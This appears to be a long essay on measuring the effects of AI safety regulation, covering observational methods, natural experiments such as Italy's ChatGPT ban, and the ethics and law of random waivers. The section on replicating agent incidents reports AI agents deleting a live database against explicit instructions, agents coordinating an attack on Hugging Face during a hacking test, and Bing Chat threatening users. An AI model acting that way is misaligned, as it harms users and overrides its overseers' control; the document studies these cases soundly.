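Researchers can check how well adjustment works when someone has also run a randomised trial. The economist Robert LaLonde made this check in 1986 using a US programme that gave up to a year of job training to people who had great trouble finding work, including former prisoners and long-term welfare recipients. According to Imbens and Xu, the programme chose participants by lot, and the trial showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

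LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and tried to reproduce the trial's results with the statistical methods of the day. The estimates varied widely, and many showed large earnings losses from training. The groups were very different from the start. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the surveys. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify which estimates were close to the trial's.

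In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed LaLonde's data and got close to the trial's answer. They used the records to estimate each person's chance of joining the programme (the propensity score) and kept only the survey members who resembled participants. Imbens and Xu conclude that observational methods can sometimes reproduce a trial. But when they applied a range of modern methods to LaLonde's data, the estimates mostly agreed with each other while the placebo tests still generally failed. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, since they can all lack the same information.

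Better data might solve the problem, and few organisations have better data than Facebook. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) took 663 randomised trials of Facebook advertising campaigns, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. They set aside the random control groups and compared users who saw an advert with eligible users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each person. They used two methods, propensity-score matching and the newer double machine learning. The table shows the median "lift", the percentage by which a campaign raised each outcome.

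| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the effect on the final steps almost fivefold. Facebook's software runs a rapid auction to choose which advert to show, using information the company doesn't keep. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the statistical models, and think a platform would have to change what it stores to fix the problem.

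In defence of observational methods, a committee choosing which of 30 systems to audit can write a page of reasons for each, which Facebook can't do for the billions of auctions it runs each day. But a regulator would have far fewer cases than Facebook, and far fewer than 5,000 facts about each. Leftover confounding makes adverts look more effective than they are, because they go to people who were likely to buy anyway. It would usually make audits look less effective than they are.

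### Just above and just below a threshold

Some safety rules apply a measure to every system that reaches a certain score, so analysts can also compare systems just above that score with those just below it. Suppose a regulator orders an audit of every release that scores 70 or more out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. A release that scores 71 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 69. Scores also vary a little from run to run, so whether a borderline release is audited depends partly on luck. The analyst can treat releases near the cutoff almost as if a lottery had assigned their audits. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

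If the incident rate without audits rose steadily from 20% at a score of 60 to 40% at a score of 80, and audits again cut it by a quarter, the average rate would be 25% for releases scoring 60 to 70 and 26.25% for those scoring 70 to 80. Comparing these averages would make audits look slightly harmful. The analyst instead fits a line to the releases on each side of 70 and compares the two lines at exactly 70. The line for lower-scoring releases ends at 30% and the line for higher-scoring releases starts at 22.5%, and the drop of 7.5 points is the true effect at that score. The analyst doesn't need to know what staff thought of each release, because the score alone determined whether it was audited.

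The method needs many releases with scores close to the cutoff. If 2,000 releases, far more than the leading AI companies make, had scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, only 80 would fall within two points of a cutoff at 70. A simple comparison of incident rates just above and below the cutoff would then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Using a wider band brings in more releases, but the answer then depends more on whether the incident rate really follows the line the analyst fitted.

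AI capability thresholds are also often defined in words, for example by whether a system could give an amateur serious help with building a weapon. Staff have to judge whether a system meets the description, and a worried team may decide more readily that it does. Their hunch can then affect which systems count as over the threshold, which the method was supposed to prevent.

Even with a numerical score, developers can partly control the result. A developer might choose which version to submit, or stop training when the system reaches 69. Developers who do this probably differ from those who let a system score 71 and accept the audit. An analyst can look for a cluster of scores just under the line, but with a dozen systems it would be hard to tell a cluster from chance. An effect measured at 70 also may not apply to systems that score 95, which worry regulators most.

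### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Governments sometimes impose restrictions for reasons unrelated to the outcome a researcher wants to study. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April. The ban wasn't a response to how Italian programmers were performing, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment on the programmers' output.

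The studies of programmers use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other countries from the change in Italy. If Italian output fell by 10% in a week when French output fell by 4% because of Easter, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of about 6%. The method assumes that without the ban the two countries would have changed by the same amount.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had an answer within three weeks. They compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output, measured by how often they published a finished version of a program, seemed to halve in the first two business days and then recover. But publishing a finished version is rare, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer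 or other organisation. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

A second version replaced this finding. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix.

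In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among those who had joined most recently.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the ban alone, which includes the same four working days. The outcomes also differed, as Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions per week. The two teams also used different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner. They even disagree about whether people in Italy could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard during the ban. Kreitmeir and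 Raschky write that both remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither was yet available there.

Both teams ran sensible checks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar effect a week earlier or before Easter the previous year. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference in trends over the eight weeks before the ban. Yet the two teams reached opposite conclusions about beginners, so passing these checks isn't enough to show that an estimate is correct.

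Both also calculate standard errors by treating users as separate cases, although Italy had only one ban. If something else happened in Italy that April, the estimates would include its effect too. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for VPNs (services that hide a user's location), so many Italians may have avoided the ban. The estimates therefore come closer to an intention-to-treat effect than to the effect of losing ChatGPT.

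*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company can't easily explain a difference between them. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI-written text and issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. An earlier version of the research, which the asset manager Mirova summarises in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated that the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the same four weeks to study how many reviews people write.

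These studies cover the ban's effects on work, markets and reviews. None examines whether it protected anyone's personal data, which was the reason for it. Privacy effects are harder to measure because a breach may never come to light, whereas programmers leave a public record of every change they make. A regulator who relied on such natural experiments could have precise figures for the harms of restrictions and almost none for their benefits.

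Safety restrictions are also less likely than a privacy ban to be imposed for reasons unrelated to the outcome being measured. A government would probably suspend a system after a run of bad incidents, and the next month would often be better even without the suspension. Economists call a similar problem in job training studies the Ashenfelter dip. People tend to enrol after a year of unusually low earnings, which would have recovered somewhat anyway.

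### Rebuilding an incident without its suspected cause

A laboratory, unlike a regulator, can repeat a case with one thing changed. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) do this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* to test news accounts of accidents with AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what actions to take. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds each accident offline in two versions that differ only in the hazard given as the cause in the news report.

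In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live website. In the rebuilt version, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the usual tests wipes the live records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

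The quantity of interest is again a difference between two rates:

effect of the hazard = Pr(harm | hazard put in) − Pr(harm | hazard taken out)

The researchers add or remove the hazard themselves, so nobody's judgement about which cases are risky can confound the estimate. The estimate is unbiased if harm is possible with the hazard and impossible without it, and the two versions differ in nothing else. Wang and colleagues add two conditions to keep the rebuilt accident close to the real one. Ordinary work on the task must lead the agent to the hazard, and the builders may not add any rule, hint or pressure that isn't in the accident report.

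The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications. That figure counts a replication as a success if a single session ends in harm, and it includes 39 replications that worked only after the team tried older models, allowed more time or filled in missing details. In the main runs, 57 of the 108 replications (53%) produced harm in at least one session.

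The same set-up can measure what a safeguard does. Wang and colleagues took replications in which the models nearly always caused harm and added a warning to each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. A neutral note of the same length left the harm rate between 83% and 98% across the five models, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. In another test, a simulated user had to confirm actions, and no model caused harm. But one of the models finished only 7 of 27 tasks under that rule, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. For safeguards built into the software, this is a strong argument against experimenting on the public, because the laboratory can estimate before release both how much harm a safeguard prevents and how much it reduces task completion.

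The quality of the replications is limited by the quality of the reports they are based on. When a different AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records, without seeing the first versions, the overall harm rates were similar, but the two sets agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents. Two commercial coding agents were tested on ten of the rebuilt accidents involving destructive actions and repeated only one.

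Some incidents are also too large to recreate. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues could test only the first step, in which agents with impossible tasks began asking each other for help. When a line in the settings listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 stuck agents posted on it. When the line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents did. The attack itself depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, which the team couldn't copy.

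An offline test also can't reproduce a developer fixing problems before an audit, or a criminal switching to another system when one becomes harder to use. Researchers can use replication to find out whether a safeguard stops an agent from deleting a database, but not whether audits make companies more careful.

### How much evidence to wait for

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if regulators require too much evidence before they act, the evidence may never arrive. They are responding to politicians and researchers who want a high standard of evidence. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that policymakers should hold risks to a high evidentiary standard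 before adopting "highly committal" policies.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A clean safety record can also mislead, as it did the engineers of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

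Their answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Process rules can produce the missing evidence, so Casper and colleagues see uncertainty about AI risks as a reason to pass such rules now.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for incident reporting and evaluations, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in these. Few people would call a duty to report incidents highly committal. The argument for acting early is weaker for restrictions. They can create evidence, but they can also remove it, because nobody finds out what harm a blocked system would have done.

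More reporting doesn't remove confounding either, so a regulator who accepts Casper and colleagues' argument has a reason to think about who gets a measure first. Supporters of random assignment reply that a lottery doesn't have to delay action. If a new law required an audit of every major release, but there were only enough auditors for half of them in the first year, the regulator could draw lots within each risk group to decide which releases go first. The auditors would start on the same day and do the same number of audits as under any other order, and nobody would have to prove beforehand that audits work.

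Such a comparison lasts only until the auditors catch up, so it can't detect benefits that take longer to appear. And if there are enough auditors for every release, the regulator can get a randomised comparison only by withholding audits from some releases.

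## The case against leaving high-stakes safety choices to chance

Measuring a restriction's effect by withholding it means leaving some systems without protection that staff thought they needed. In the earlier example, randomly cancelling 5% of the audits that staff ordered led to about four additional serious incidents among 2,000 releases. That may be acceptable if the worst incident is a stolen customer database. Opponents of random assignment are thinking of systems that might help someone shut down a power grid or spread a disease, where a single wrong waiver could do more harm than all the other decisions combined.

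### When doctors may toss a coin

Doctors faced this objection long before regulators did. A doctor who believes one drug works better than another seems to wrong half her patients if she assigns the drugs at random. The usual answer is that she may run a trial only when there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better.

Freedman (1987) points out in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that this answer, taken literally, rules out nearly every trial. If the evidence on the two sides has to balance exactly, which he calls theoretical equipoise, the first pair of patients or a doctor's hunch can upset the balance. He proposed a weaker condition, clinical equipoise, which holds when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. The doctor running the trial may prefer one treatment, as long as she accepts that competent colleagues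 prefer the other. He adds that the trial must be good enough for a successful result to settle the disagreement.

Experts disagree about many AI restrictions, but that disagreement, the basis of clinical equipoise, is a poor reason to randomise when one side fears a disaster. Suppose 19 experts out of 20 think that waiving a restriction would save $2 million, while the twentieth thinks it would cost $100 million on average because of a small chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers each expert equally likely to be right should expect the waiver to lose $3.1 million, even though almost every expert favours it. In a drug trial, an even split among doctors usually means that neither treatment is a very bad choice, because the harm to any one patient is limited, whereas a waiver that goes wrong can harm any number of people.

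Freedman's demand for a decisive trial is even harder to meet. If a restriction removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each time it applies, and the regulator waives it ten times a year, there is about a 90% chance of no disaster in the first ten years. The regulator would probably see the same clean record if the restriction did nothing. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per waiver is below 1 in 1,000, the regulator would need about 3,000 waivers without a disaster, which would take 300 years. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, that many waivers would cause about three disasters on average.

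Freedman's standard therefore rules out starting a trial of a restriction meant mainly to prevent very rare disasters. This is probably the most convincing objection to random waivers, and it doesn't depend on any theory of rights. It is much weaker against trials of measures meant to prevent fraud or data leaks, which happen often enough for a trial to count them.

### What a government owes its residents

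Freedman's argument rests on a doctor's duty to her patients, which regulators don't have. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), the ethicist Douglas MacKay starts instead from the view that governments owe their residents certain goods, including personal security, health care and education. He argues that they therefore owe residents the most effective proven policy for providing each good, as long as the policy respects people's rights and a government that raised and spent money justly could afford to sustain it.

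Under MacKay's principle of policy equipoise, a government may run or authorise a trial only if, for each arm, experts either know that it is better than this best proven policy or reasonably disagree about whether it is. Since personal security is one of the goods on his list, the principle probably covers restrictions that protect people from serious harm. If experts agree that such a restriction works and society can afford it, the government may not waive it at random.

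MacKay tests the principle on Homebase, a New York City programme that helped households at risk of homelessness with problems such as overdue rent. In 2010 the city held a lottery among 415 applicants, and 208 got help while 207 did not. Critics said the city already knew that the programme worked. More than 90% of the households it had helped between 2004 and 2009 stayed out of shelters for at least a year. That figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed out without help. The city was turning away about 1,500 eligible households a year for lack of money, and the trial didn't increase the number that went without help.

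MacKay doesn't accept that a shortage of places automatically justifies a lottery. On his account, the city was wrong to use one if experts couldn't reasonably doubt that Homebase worked and if a just budget would have paid for everyone. A regulator that draws lots because it has too few auditors should expect the same complaint. Katy Naples-Mitchell, a lawyer at Harvard Law School, made that complaint to Law360 about trials of free legal help, asking why the money for the study doesn't go to public defenders instead.

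Bret Bucklen, who directs research for Pennsylvania's prisons, gave Law360 the standard reply, that withholding a programme would be wrong if officials already knew it worked, but then they would have no need to evaluate it. Abramowicz and colleagues likewise rule out randomised trials of parachutes. But people disagree about what is already known. Naples-Mitchell thinks research has shown beyond doubt that jailing people before trial harms them, so she considers any experiment that denies someone release indefensible.

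Somebody therefore has to decide whose disagreement counts. 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, cites a definition of equipoise based on disagreement among "reasonable and informed stakeholders". In AI, many of the best-informed people work for the developers, who have a financial interest in finding restrictions unnecessary. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous* denies that policy can have an equivalent of clinical equipoise. That seems too strong, since specialists in a policy can disagree as honestly as doctors do. But a regulator would need an independent panel to judge whether the specialists honestly disagree, and the panel would have to consider how bad the worst outcome is as well as how divided the experts are.

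### People who never agreed to take part

People in a drug trial consent to take part, can leave, and may benefit from the drug. If a regulator randomly waives a limit on an AI system's hacking abilities, the harm may fall on hospital patients whose records are lost in an attack. These patients have never used the system, don't know about the trial and can't leave it. Nobody can ask for their consent beforehand because there is no way to know who will be harmed.

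Abramowicz and colleagues reply that governments change rules all the time without asking everyone affected. They see no ethical bar to lifting a restriction for a random few systems if a government may lift it for all of them. Medicine is different because a patient has a right to decide what happens to her body, and no government could force a new drug on the whole population either. They also consider the objection, which goes back to Kant, that a trial uses people merely as a means. They answer that it would apply equally to a universal policy that officials adopt partly to find out whether it works.

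MacKay agrees that consent isn't always necessary, but he also doesn't think it is always enough. People often misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In the Homebase trial, households that refused to enter the lottery couldn't get the help during the enrolment period, so the consent of those who entered may not have meant much.

These replies work only for a government that could properly have lifted the restriction for everyone. On MacKay's principle, no government could properly do that with a restriction that experts agree people need. The replies work even less well for private AI companies, which choose many of their own safeguards. A company that waives a safeguard at random has no public mandate to expose strangers to the consequences, and MacKay's principle doesn't cover trials that no government runs, funds or authorises.

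Asking only the developers for consent would make matters worse. Abramowicz and colleagues point out that people volunteer for trials of legal rules when they have a chance of more lenient treatment, such as a drug court instead of an ordinary one, but not when they have a chance of harsher treatment. AI developers would presumably do the same, agreeing to trials that might free them from a restriction and refusing trials that might impose one. Voluntary trials would therefore mostly test the changes that put outsiders at risk.

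### Adding a measure and taking one away

MacKay's principle permits a trial arm that experts know to be better than the best affordable policy. So if everyone agreed that audits help, but a regulator couldn't afford an extra one for every system, it could choose at random which systems get one, but it couldn't cancel audits at random. Adding audits at random also puts different people at risk than cancelling them does.

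| Random decision | Who loses if it turns out badly | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an audit to a release that staff passed over | The developer, through fees and delay | They can stop the audit |
| Delay a release that staff had cleared | The developer and people waiting for the system | They can end the delay, but not recover the time |
| Cancel an audit that staff had ordered | Users and outsiders | They can order it later, perhaps after an incident |
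| Waive a restriction that staff had imposed | Often outsiders | They can restore it, but criminals keep what they have gained |

Delaying deployment can increase risk. If a system can find flaws in hospital software, delaying its release by two months gives attackers two more months to find those flaws first. But a regulator can compensate a developer for lost sales much more easily than it can compensate the victims of an attack.

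Adding restrictions at random can't test the ones that staff already impose. A regulator who doesn't want to waive those at random could instead compare two forms of protection. It might require identity checks for a randomly chosen half of the systems and block the dangerous functions in the other half.

Critics made a similar demand in the 1990s, when researchers in poor countries tested a cheap way of using the drug AZT to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Some mothers got a placebo, which the critics thought was wrong because rich countries already had a more expensive treatment that worked. Comparing two protections, with no unprotected group, avoids this problem, but the difference between them will probably be small, so detecting it takes more cases. Such a comparison also can't show whether either protection works at all, only which works better.

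### Do people object to the trial itself?

People can object to a trial even when both options are acceptable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. In one version he prints the checklist on every doctor's badge, in another he hangs it on the wall as a poster, and in a third he assigns patients at random to the badge or the poster to see which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the trial 2.74.

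Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in six of seven other topics. In a scenario about designing self-driving vehicles, 28% of people objected to the trial, while 11.5% objected to one policy and 19% to the other. In the four studies where the researchers sorted participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by it either.

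Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) think much of this apparent aversion to experiments is a statistical mistake. In *Experimentation Aversion*, they imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%, even though none of them objects to experiments. They think a fair test would compare each person's rating of the trial with their rating of the option that person rates lower. Meyer and colleagues had shown each participant only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison for seven of the nine scenarios. The trials scored 3.48 and the lower-rated options 3.44, which shows no sign that people dislike trials themselves.

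In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a trial comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the trial lower than the policy they themselves liked less. The exception was self-driving vehicles, where the trial rated higher (3.62 against 3.31). Across the five scenarios, 44% of people ranked the trial worst, but 37% ranked it best.

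Later replications gave mixed results. Mažar and two colleagues repeated one of the original studies and ran six altered versions (Mažar 2023, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*). According to *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli 2023), the unaltered repetition found the aversion again, while the altered versions found it on some measures but not others. Bas and colleagues object that the team changed too many things at once to show which changes mattered. Some people clearly dislike some trials of policies they would accept, but nobody can yet predict which trials they will dislike.

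Randomly waiving a restriction would face more opposition than any trial in these studies, because it would leave some systems without a restriction that staff thought necessary. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people object to a trial when they object to one of its options. They recommend leaving such options out, which favours trials that add measures or compare two protections.

Supporters of trials answer that an untested policy is also an experiment, but without a control group. The education company Pearson drew criticism for showing encouraging messages to students at some randomly chosen schools and not at others. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a company afraid of such criticism might have followed its instincts and given everyone the worse version. Meyer told the magazine Nautilus that heads of companies and hospitals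 have no magical knowledge of what works. Officials may still prefer to act on instinct. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian agencies found it easier to introduce a programme on a large scale, despite its uncertain effects, than to phase it in so that researchers could study it.

This answer works well when the alternative to a trial is applying the same guess to everybody, as it was at Pearson. It is weaker when staff decide case by case. Staff who restrict only the systems that look dangerous are using information about each one, and a random waiver ignores some of that information. The harm depends on how good their judgement is.

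### The yearly price of a random waiver

The price of a random override is easy to write down:

yearly price = override rate × decisions per year × expected loss from the worse choice

A hypothetical regulator that imposes 200 restrictions a year and waives 5% of them at random would waive ten. If each waiver caused an average loss of $2 million, the waivers would cost $20 million a year.

The $2 million is the harm that the restriction would have prevented minus what the restriction would have cost. The regulator might reach this figure by estimating an 80% chance that restrictions of this kind work, with a net benefit of $3.75 million each, and a 20% chance that they are useless and waste $5 million each (0.8 × 3.75 − 0.2 × 5 = 2). If staff chose no better than chance, the expected loss would be zero and the trial would cost only its administration.

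The value of a trial's result depends on how many later decisions it informs. If the restrictions turn out to be useless, dropping them saves $5 million per decision. With a 20% chance of that result, a perfectly reliable answer is worth $1 million per decision, or $200 million a year at 200 decisions a year. A five-year trial would cost $100 million and pay for itself after 100 later decisions, or six months. If the systems changed so fast that the answer went out of date in three months, the trial would cost more than the answer was worth.

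No real trial gives a perfectly reliable answer, though. Over five years, this override would produce 50 waived cases and 950 restricted ones. If restrictions cut the incident rate from 30% to 20%, the estimated effect would have a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, and the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect. A regulator who took a disappointing result at face value might drop a restriction that works.

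If each waiver also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss rises by $100 million per waived case, or $1 billion a year for ten waivers. This risk also removes most of the trial's benefit. Even if the trial found that the restriction had no effect on ordinary incidents, the regulator would keep it because of the possible disaster, and ten waivers a year would provide almost no evidence about that risk.

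Supporters can use the same figures to argue for finding out whether the restriction works. If it doesn't prevent the disaster, all 200 systems carry the risk every year, at an expected cost of $20 billion, while officials feel safe because they believe in the restriction. This is a good reason to test the restriction, but not by waiving it. Attacking the safeguard in a laboratory, or giving extra protection to randomly chosen systems, would at least not add to the danger.

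The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the probability of a disaster, which nobody can measure. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the possible disaster adds only $1 million a year to the expected cost, and the trial is again well worth its cost. People who disagree only about this probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the trial.

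The formula also omits the cost of running a trial. Abramowicz and colleagues recommend starting with rules that apply to a small, well-defined group, because telling each member which rules apply to it costs little. The leading AI developers are such a group, but there are so few of them that a trial would produce very imprecise estimates.

### Cheaper trials and what they give up

Randomising only the close calls can reduce the expected loss. Suppose that 40 of the 200 restrictions are close calls, with an expected loss of $0.2 million each if waived, and that the other 160 would lose $2.45 million each. The average is still $2 million. If the regulator tosses a fair coin for each of the 40 and keeps the other 160 in place, it waives about 20 restrictions a year, at an expected loss of $4 million instead of $20 million.

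After five years, the trial can compare 100 waived cases with 100 restricted ones. With incident rates around 20%, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 percentage points, slightly smaller than with the 5% override. But the effect is probably smaller in close cases, so it is harder to detect, and the trial provides no evidence about the 160 systems that worried staff most. Abramowicz and colleagues mention a lender that relaxed its standards for randomly chosen borrowers near the cutoff, and warn that effects near a cutoff may be a poor guide to the effect of a whole policy.

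Staff must also count possible disasters when they decide which cases are close. If each waiver carried the 1-in-1,000 risk described above, 20 waivers a year would add $2 billion to the expected cost, twice as much as the ten waivers under the original override. The regulator should exclude from randomisation any system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, even if its ordinary costs and benefits are evenly balanced.

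Adaptive assignment, the method used by the advertising software described earlier, shifts cases away from the option that seems worse as results arrive. *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2017) discusses the ethics of such designs in medicine. These designs lose precision because they make the groups unequal. With 200 systems and an incident rate of about 20%, the standard error of the estimated difference is 5.7 percentage points if half the systems are restricted and 9.4 points if 90% are.

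They also need careful analysis when the danger changes over time. Suppose a restriction has no effect, and the incident rate is 10% for the first 100 systems and 20% for the next 100. The regulator restricts 50 of the first group and, after early results happen to favour the restriction, 90 of the second. Overall, 16.4% of the restricted systems have an incident and 11.7% of the others do, so the restriction looks harmful because most restricted systems came later. Comparing systems within each period fixes this. There is no such fix for slow feedback, because if harm takes a year to come to light, the regulator will have drawn lots for most of the systems before it has any reason to change the odds.

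A stopping rule ends the trial once the answer is clear. Under Freedman's principle, that is when no open-minded expert who saw the results would still prefer the losing option. Trials can easily continue past that point. *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) cites aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. Researchers ran 64 trials of it, although the estimate of its effect had settled after 12.

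Frequent checks of the results also make false alarms more likely. If a measure has no effect and analysts test for an effect five times during the trial, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. They can use a stricter threshold at each check, but then they need more cases to detect a real effect. A stopping rule also can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe, because the catastrophe may be the first clear signal of harm.

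In 2021, the economist Yusuke Narita proposed a trial design that considers what participants want and what is likely to help them. Each participant gets the same budget of play money to spend on chances of receiving the different treatments, and a treatment costs less for people it is predicted to help more. The researchers then assign treatments by lottery, using the odds each person bought. They keep every chance above zero so that they can correct for the differing odds by weighting the results. Narita applied the design to data from a water-cleaning experiment in Kenya and calculated that it would have left participants better off than an ordinary trial and measured the effects about as precisely.

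It is harder to see how this would work for AI restrictions. The participants would be developers, and most would spend their whole budget on avoiding restrictions, while the people at risk would have no budget. A regulator could give a budget to someone who represents the public, or ignore preferences and use only the predicted effects. The second option amounts to the risk-score lottery described earlier.

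### What the law allows

A developer that loses a lottery can complain that a competitor was allowed to release a similar system. Abramowicz and colleagues think that a US agency could usually defend itself. In 1973 a federal appeals court held in *Aguayo v. Richardson* that a state may try a programme on some people before extending it to everyone. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection requires only a rational reason for the difference in treatment, unless the government discriminates against a protected class. Wanting to learn what works is such a reason, although another court could disagree.

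Judges tend to dislike official decisions made by coin toss. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from office for tossing a coin to decide which parent would have a child over Christmas. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a trial, unlike a single toss, produces useful information. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked "checkerboard" laws, such as an imagined one that bans abortion only for women born in even years, arguing that no single principle could justify both halves of such a law. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that the need to learn can justify both arms of a trial.

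A random draw doesn't make the outcome fair to the losers. MacKay (2020) stresses in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* that a trial distributes benefits, whatever its scientific purpose. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* reports that in trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people who lost the draw for cash payments thought the division was unfair. AI developers would have more money at stake than these households, and better lawyers to challenge the result.

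Random audits may conflict with a different part of the US constitution, the protection against unreasonable searches. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that, under this protection, the police may not stop drivers at random to check their licences and registration. A regulator that wanted to inspect a developer's private files would need to check that its power to search covers developers it doesn't suspect of anything.

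Equal protection binds governments, but a company that waives its own safeguards has to worry about negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. A random waiver looks bad by this test. Staff had concluded that the restriction was worth its cost, and the trial's own records would show a court that they waived it anyway. Freedman offers a partial defence, since he argues that a doctor commits no malpractice by ignoring a preference that the profession doesn't share. A company could therefore protect itself somewhat by randomising only where outside experts disagree, and by recording that they do. But AI developers have nothing as settled as medical practice to point to, and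 a court might not accept the value of learning as an excuse for harm to a stranger.

Some legal duties apply to everyone, so an agency can't assign them at random. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce the risks, so no provider can be assigned to a group without evaluations. An agency can still randomise measures that go beyond the legal minimum, or the order in which providers become subject to a new duty. To randomise the duty itself, it would normally need a law that provides for the trial. The US Congress passed such a law in 2003, when it ordered randomised trials of programmes for chronically ill people on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. One of these programmes consisted of phone calls from nurses, which patients could refuse.

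## Whether forecasts of a decision's effect require random decisions

A trial of audits or restrictions measures their effect only after incidents have happened. A developer deciding whether to release a model would rather know the effect of the release beforehand. It could ask forecasters for the chance of a serious incident if it releases the model and the chance if it holds the model back. The difference between the two would be the predicted effect.

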